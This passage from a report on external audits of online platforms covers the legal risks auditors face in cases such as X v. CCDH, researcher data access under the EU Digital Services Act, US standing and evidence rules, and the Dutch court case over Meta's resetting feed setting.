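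In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its Instagram project broke the platform's terms on automated data collection. Facebook also argued the project violated the GDPR, because the volunteers' feeds contained posts by people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that it kept only the tracked creators' posts and deleted everything else as soon as the data reached its server. It took Facebook's mention of a "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, but Facebook denied making such a threat. In July, AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted the data, so no court considered either side's argument.

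The privacy objection is stronger against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU, because AlgorithmWatch received other people's posts on its server before deleting them. Filtering the data in the volunteer's browser would have avoided this. Bodo and colleagues, who built a browser plugin called Robin in Amsterdam, obtained volunteers' informed consent and limited the plugin to an approved list of websites, with a form for justifying each addition. Safeguards like these meet the privacy objection, but they don't stop a platform from enforcing a term of service that bans all automated collection.

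### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that publishes research on hate speech and misinformation. For a February 2023 report, it collected tweets from ten accounts that Twitter had reinstated, using a free scraping program that works through the site's search function (*X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*). The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that CCDH had accepted terms prohibiting scraping without consent when it opened a Twitter account in 2019. Twitter, by then renamed X, sued in July 2023, seeking compensation for the loss of advertisers that it said had left because of CCDH's work.

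Judge Charles Breyer threw out the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. The basic problem with the contract claim was that copying tweets had cost X almost nothing, while the loss it complained of came from advertisers reading what CCDH published. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups argue, in the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover for damage to their reputation. If companies could, an auditor who broke one clause could owe a company all the revenue it lost because of a true report.

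X also sued under the hacking law, because CCDH had used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses tweets. Breyer dismissed that claim too, because X hadn't shown the kind of technological harm the law requires. But he didn't rule that using a borrowed login is legal, so it remains riskier than using an invented account.

X appealed, and the civil liberties groups supported CCDH again in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). At the hearing in autumn 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The appeals court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, so Breyer's dismissal still stands.

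Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years in court. California law lets defendants in such cases seek early dismissal and recover their legal fees, but many other places have no such rule. Media Matters, a larger American watchdog that X sued over a report about ads appearing next to extremist posts, says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute. An appeals court ruled in December 2025 that X could also pursue its lawsuits against the group in Ireland and Singapore (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)). A tenants' group or a drivers' union couldn't afford a legal fight like this, even if its test was sound.

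X has also made the damages in its contract claims easier to calculate. Since November 2024, its terms have set them at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Most audits, including the one with AI agents, would stay well below that limit.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers two kinds of access to data. It applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

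| | Non-public data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at a university or other non-profit research organisation | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies and associations |
| Who decides | A national regulator | The platform |
| What they can get | Internal data, for example on recommendations or ad targeting | Data that anyone can see on the platform |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |

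Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. Discrimination in job ads would qualify, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. All applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, request only the data they need and keep it secure.

The detailed rules for non-public data have applied since 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to the national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, decides whether to order access. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Under these rules, a university team could apply for Meta's data on the gender breakdown of people shown real job ads across a country, which Global Witness could only estimate from a few ads of its own.

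On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One of the three violations concerned researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected to X's application process and to its terms of service, which barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. X had sued CCDH in the United States for breaking such a term. X has challenged the Commission's decision in court. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

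A person who has lost a job or a flat can't use Article 40 just because a platform affected them. They would have to do research that meets its conditions, and few individuals could. A union could apply for public data as an association if it could show that it is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. For internal data, it would need a university partner.

Article 40 is of little use to Uber drivers or people screened by hiring software, because it covers neither Uber nor the companies that sell such software to employers. Drivers and job applicants are still better off requesting their own personal data. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't expressly allow them to run experiments with invented accounts, so TikTok could still close the accounts a team creates for testing.

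### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Consumer Reports argued in 2022 that fear of lawsuits keeps researchers from testing algorithms in the public interest, and called for changes to hacking, contract and copyright law. It considers outside audits necessary because a company that pays for its own audit can choose which products the auditor examines and what information to hand over.

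The most detailed American proposal was in early versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill first drafted in 2021. It would have protected journalists and researchers who scraped public information, collected data from consenting users or created research accounts. In return, they would have had to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading them or overloading the platform. Congress hasn't passed the bill. For AI models, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers, and not to suspend their accounts without an independent review.

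The first of companies' three main objections is privacy. Their best example is Cambridge Analytica, because the person who collected the data was a university researcher. That case is a good argument against protecting every researcher who holds an academic post, but a much weaker one for punishing a project that keeps only ads or the posts of public figures. A safe harbour could require projects to keep only that kind of data.

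Fraud is a harder problem. On a hiring site, a fake employer may be an auditor or a criminal collecting applicants' personal details, and the site can't tell which when the account opens. LinkedIn, Glassdoor and Monster gave statements in the Sandvig case about their efforts to remove false accounts. The risk of fraud justifies letting a site suspend suspicious accounts, but not suing an auditor once the account's purpose is known.

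The third objection is security. Heavy automated traffic can slow a site down, but a limit on the number of requests would solve this. Commercial scrapers might also call themselves researchers to get around the site's defences, which a ban on selling the data would discourage.

The simplest workable legal protection would shield auditors from lawsuits and prosecution but let platforms keep blocking bots. It would help groups like CCDH, though it wouldn't have kept the NYU team's accounts open. Protecting accounts as well would require some way for platforms to recognise auditors, and a platform that knows which accounts are tests can treat them differently. Auditors could avoid this by registering their accounts with a regulator or university, which would reveal them to the platform only if it closed the accounts or threatened to sue.

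### What each participant risks

A volunteer mainly risks losing an account, which matters little if the account was made for the test but is serious if it holds years of messages or brings in work. Volunteers also have to trust the organiser with their data, which may include other people's posts. Neither Facebook nor X sued the volunteers or ordinary users in the disputes described here. Someone who only photographs their own screen, as the Instacart shoppers did, runs very little legal risk.

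A researcher in the United States is unlikely to face prosecution for opening a fake account that anyone could open. The risk increases if they borrow someone's login, get around a technical block or continue after a cease-and-desist letter. Students who help share that risk, and Mislove told the court that this weighed heavily on his mind. The more likely danger is that a platform closes the researcher's accounts halfway through a study, or cuts off data they need for other work, as Facebook did to the NYU team.

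The organiser faces the most legal risk, because a company that sues will probably target the group that designed the test, stored the data and published the results. In Europe, the organiser is also responsible under the GDPR for the data it pools. Organisers can also face pressure from governments. In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech, including Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). A small group can reduce its legal risk by getting legal advice before it recruits anyone and by choosing a method that the company or the law already permits, such as buying ads or making data access requests.

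## What courts require of evidence from outside tests

An outside test can be lawful and well designed and still not give anyone the right to sue. In a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a personal injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Judges decide whether the plaintiff has standing before they consider how good the test was.

### Testers as plaintiffs

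In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court established that a housing tester can have standing to sue. Staff at a Virginia property company told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no flats available, and told a white tester that it did. Neither wanted to rent. The Court held that Coleman could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and the company had lied to her. The white tester was needed for the comparison, but he had no claim as a tester because he had been told the truth.

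The Court has since become stricter about what counts as an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses claim damages for the false flags, but not the other 6,332, whose flags had stayed in the company's files. By the same reasoning, a job applicant whose low score never reached an employer might have no federal claim, even if the score was unfair.

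Courts have not settled how far *Havens* protects people who test websites. Deborah Laufer, who is disabled, sued hundreds of hotels because their booking pages lacked information about accessibility, though she didn't plan to stay at them. Appeals courts disagreed about whether the missing information injured her. The Supreme Court took up one of her cases in 2023 but found it moot and didn't answer the question.

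A sock puppet can't be injured, so a court deciding on standing would ask whether its operator was. A Black tester who opens an account under her own name and gets false answers about vacancies is in much the same position as Coleman. A researcher who runs 80 invented profiles from a script differs from Coleman because nobody with the traits on those profiles received the worse treatment. But an auditor without standing can still be a witness. The plaintiff can be someone the system affected, and the test accounts can supply evidence of how it works.

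### People who never saw the ad

Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., was looking for a flat in 2018, while several property companies were advertising theirs on Facebook to people aged 50 or under. She sued when she learned of this, but the Fourth Circuit held in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025) that she had no standing. She had never contacted the companies or searched for their flats. She had only scrolled through her feed without seeing the ads, and the court said millions of people could claim the same.

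The plaintiff argued that she had lost an equal chance of seeing the ads. The court answered that belonging to the disfavoured age group was not a personal injury. It also found that she could only speculate that she would have seen the ads without the age limit. The companies had also targeted people by interests such as pets and luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm then chose among the eligible users.

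This reasoning is a serious obstacle to lawsuits based on paired-ad tests. If a skewed system shows an ad to 57 of every 1,000 Black users instead of 65, eight in every 1,000 miss it because of the skew, but nobody can identify them.

The Fourth Circuit contrasted her case with *Vargas v. Facebook*, an unpublished Ninth Circuit ruling from 2023. The plaintiff in *Vargas* and a friend of a different race had searched Facebook Marketplace for housing at the same time, with the same criteria, and the friend got ads that the plaintiff didn't. The Ninth Circuit found this enough for standing at the start of a case. The comparison is nearly worthless as a measurement, because two searches can differ by chance, but it identified a particular person who had asked for something and received less. A group planning a federal lawsuit therefore needs both some people with documented requests like this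 and a larger test to show that their results weren't due to chance.

Opiotennione involved the same two D.C. laws that the Equal Rights Center is using against Meta. The Center sued in the local court, under a consumer law that lets public interest groups sue on behalf of a class of consumers, and the court let the case proceed. The two cases differ in other ways, but the choice of court seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence.

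### Organisations as plaintiffs

*Havens* also let a fair-housing group sue, because the company's practices had hindered the group's counselling and referral work. Many groups later argued that they had standing because they had spent money countering something they opposed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected most such claims in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case brought by anti-abortion doctors and their associations. The Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy. It said that in *Havens* the company had interfered with the group's "core business activities", namely its housing counselling.

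In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court kept the result of *Havens* but narrowed the reason for it. *The Standing Analysis in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, goes too far in saying that the Court in effect "abandons" *Havens*. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Clarifies Organizational Standing in FDA-Related Ruling* more cautiously says that harm to a group's core activities still counts toward standing, but harm to its advocacy doesn't.

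On either reading, an organisation can't treat the cost of an audit as its injury. A housing adviser whose clients keep losing flats because of false information has a much better claim than a research group that discovers the same practice. Some courts were already strict before 2024. The Fifth Circuit (2023) ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit by a Louisiana fair-housing group that had sent testers to an apartment complex over several years. A Ninth Circuit panel then applied the 2024 ruling against voting-rights groups, according to a party's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) in another case. The voting-rights case was still open in April 2025, when fair-housing agencies filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae Community Groups* (2025) supporting the groups.

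### From complaint to verdict

Once a plaintiff has standing, the amount of evidence they need rises as the case goes on.

| Stage | What the court asks | How far outside evidence has got |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Is the claim plausible if the alleged facts are true? | The college-ad study helped the Equal Rights Center pass this stage |
| Discovery | Are the requested records relevant, and worth the cost of producing them? | The Center can now seek Meta's delivery records |
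| Summary judgment | Could a reasonable jury find for the plaintiff on this evidence? | The Center's case doesn't seem to have reached this stage |
| Trial | Is the claim more likely true than not? | A New Mexico jury heard about decoy accounts posing as children |

An audit is most useful at the first stage of a lawsuit, because it turns a suspicion into a specific factual allegation. It isn't essential even then, since Mobley got past Workday's motion to dismiss with little more than his own rejections. The New Mexico evidence was the only evidence to reach a jury, but the jurors didn't have to assess a statistical comparison between groups.

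To win a disparate impact case about hiring, plaintiffs must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked. Housing law follows similar steps. Most audits address only the disparity. The experiment that split Facebook ad budgets between groups is an exception because it also tested an alternative.

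Under the European rule, Global Witness's ads for different occupations were enough to shift the burden of proof to Meta in the Netherlands. A US judge could well want a test that controls for qualifications before asking the company to justify its system.

American courts often start assessing the size of a disparity from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about jury selection. The Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance explained it. One of the trials with Strayer's college ads found a gap of about 4.6 standard deviations, which easily passes this test. But passing only shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. With enough data, even a gap of half a percentage point would pass, so a judge may also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter.

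### Expert evidence and Rule 702

An auditor who testifies about what a test means is an expert witness, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that each of these must be more likely true than not. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this was added because many courts had been admitting doubtful expert testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

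Random assignment and matched pairs are standard scientific methods, so a well-run audit's methods should be easy to defend. Showing that the results apply to the case can be harder, as with the Equal Rights Center's evidence from North Carolina. Excluded data is also open to challenge. The Instacart audit had good reasons for leaving out more than half of its participants' data, but an opposing lawyer would question each one.

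Furman says Rule 702 also covers an expert's reliance on AI, so auditors who use AI to label their results have to defend the labeling too. For example, an expert could use the human checks from the audit of TikTok's ads to give an error rate, but would also have to show that the AI model's errors weren't more common for one group of accounts than for another.

A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting the AI's output without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought that term too broad. The committee's revised draft covers only AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output, and requires the party to notify the other side.

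Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above Furman's sent it back for more study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule couldn't take effect for at least three years.

Even the revised draft would probably not cover a plain log of what an audited system did, because it applies only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. If a chatbot scores a résumé 62, the auditor offers that score as evidence of how the chatbot behaved, not of what the applicant deserves. An AI model's count of the undisclosed ads in a feed is different, because the auditor wants the court to accept the count as correct.

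### Screenshots and logs

A party must also authenticate its evidence by giving the court enough reason to find that an item is what the party says it is. This standard is easier to meet than Rule 702's. A shopper can testify that she took a screenshot of her phone at a certain time. For thousands of automatically recorded pages, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party describe the process that produced them and show that it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses whether to repeal that provision, which critics say confuses whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. Rule 902 also lets a qualified person certify electronic records in writing, for example by confirming that a copy has the same hash as the original.

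The table lists the records an auditor should keep, beyond the log of inputs and outputs.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| A dated plan with the prediction, sample size and rules for excluding data | Nobody chose the analysis to fit the results |
| Every run, including failed and discarded ones | The data are sufficient and complete |
| Original files, with the name of the person who captured each one and a hash made that day | The evidence is genuine |
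| The code, software versions and human checks of any AI labels | Another expert can examine and repeat the method |
| Results from repeating identical inputs | How much the system varies by itself |
| What each real tester asked for and what answer came back | A particular person was injured |
| Services an organisation couldn't provide because of the practice, separate from the cost of the test | The organisation was injured |

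An expert who prepares a report for the court generally has to disclose the data behind it. Organisers therefore shouldn't promise volunteers that nobody else will see their records, though a judge can restrict who sees them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Good evidence of a disparity is of little use unless someone can enforce a law against it. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority (Executive Order 14281). In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact in lending. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive its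 funding. In January 2026, the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact regulations.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has recognised it for age discrimination at work and for housing. Applicants and tenants can still sue, as Mobley has. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, private plaintiffs haven't been able to enforce the disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, so they can't bring those cases in place of the Justice Department.

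The agencies' power to investigate may be the greater loss for people outside a company. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone has sued, but a rejected applicant usually has to sue and get past a motion to dismiss to obtain them. Outside evidence is therefore more important than it was.

Plaintiffs can also still bring claims of disparate treatment. A test that changes only the name on a résumé supports such a claim better than a difference in overall rates, because it shows that the name affected the result. They would still have to prove intent, which is difficult if the vendor didn't know what its model had learned.

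States can fill part of the gap. The Biden administration used the federal consumer law against car dealers and pharmacies over discriminatory practices. Brody points out that state consumer laws often copy that law's wording, and that some incorporate federal precedents. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so the records should still exist when an applicant gets the right to see them.

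### A setting that reset itself

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had much less to prove when it sued Meta on 8 September 2025. Since 2022, Facebook and Instagram had offered a chronological feed that didn't depend on profiling. According to the group's summary of the summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the apps switched users who chose this feed back to the profiled one whenever they closed and reopened the app. Facebook put the option in a separate settings menu. On Instagram's Android app, users saw only the logo, with no sign that tapping it offered a choice.

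The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each feed without profiling and to make the choice directly and easily accessible. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta had broken these rules. It gave Meta two weeks to make Dutch users' choices permanent, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay, up to €5 million (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). According to *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (DLA Piper, 2025), the court reasoned that someone who picks the chronological feed has made a deliberate choice, and that Meta undid it without any action by the user. The court called this a dark pattern, a design that impairs people's ability to choose freely.

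Anyone with a phone, including the judge, could check that the app reset the setting. Bits of Freedom didn't need a comparison group, an estimate of anyone's race, an explanation of the algorithm or many observations. If the app kept the setting half the time, the chance of ten resets in a row would be about 0.1% ($0.5^{10}$), whereas detecting a 5-percentage-point gap between two groups can take more than 3,000 queries. The law also prohibited the resets themselves, so Bits of Freedom didn't have to show that they affected some users more than others.

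Standing was also simple, because Dutch law lets a representative non-profit sue on behalf of everyone affected, and no individual user had to prove an injury. The requirements are lighter if the non-profit has no commercial aim and doesn't ask for damages. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, Meta argued that regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. But the Amsterdam court took 24 days, while the Irish regulator took about a year to open an investigation after Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to it in April 2025 (EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*).

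Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) to suspend the orders until the end of January 2026, and the court gave it until the end of December. Meta made most of the changes by 6 January, about three months after the ruling.

In the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta no longer disputed the breach and argued mainly that the case wasn't urgent. On 10 March the judges upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million; Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

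Bits of Freedom lost its argument that many Instagram users wouldn't realise that a small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu with the other feed. Meta replied that the symbol commonly marks a menu, and the judges found this plausible enough. The group could have asked a hundred users to switch feeds and counted how many managed it, which would have given the court firmer evidence to weigh against Meta's explanation.

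These were preliminary proceedings, so the finding that Meta broke the law isn't final. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) quotes Meta as planning to challenge it in "full scale" proceedings. Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

Checking whether Meta had obeyed was harder than proving the breach. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom says that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders, but that finding this out took months of repeated testing. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. At a rate of 4%, a random group of 20 testers would have a 44% chance ($0.96^{20}$) of including nobody with the old design, and bringing that chance below 5% would take 74 testers.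 A tester who saw the old design couldn't tell whether the cause was the gradual rollout, a bug, one of Meta's own experiments or a decision not to comply.
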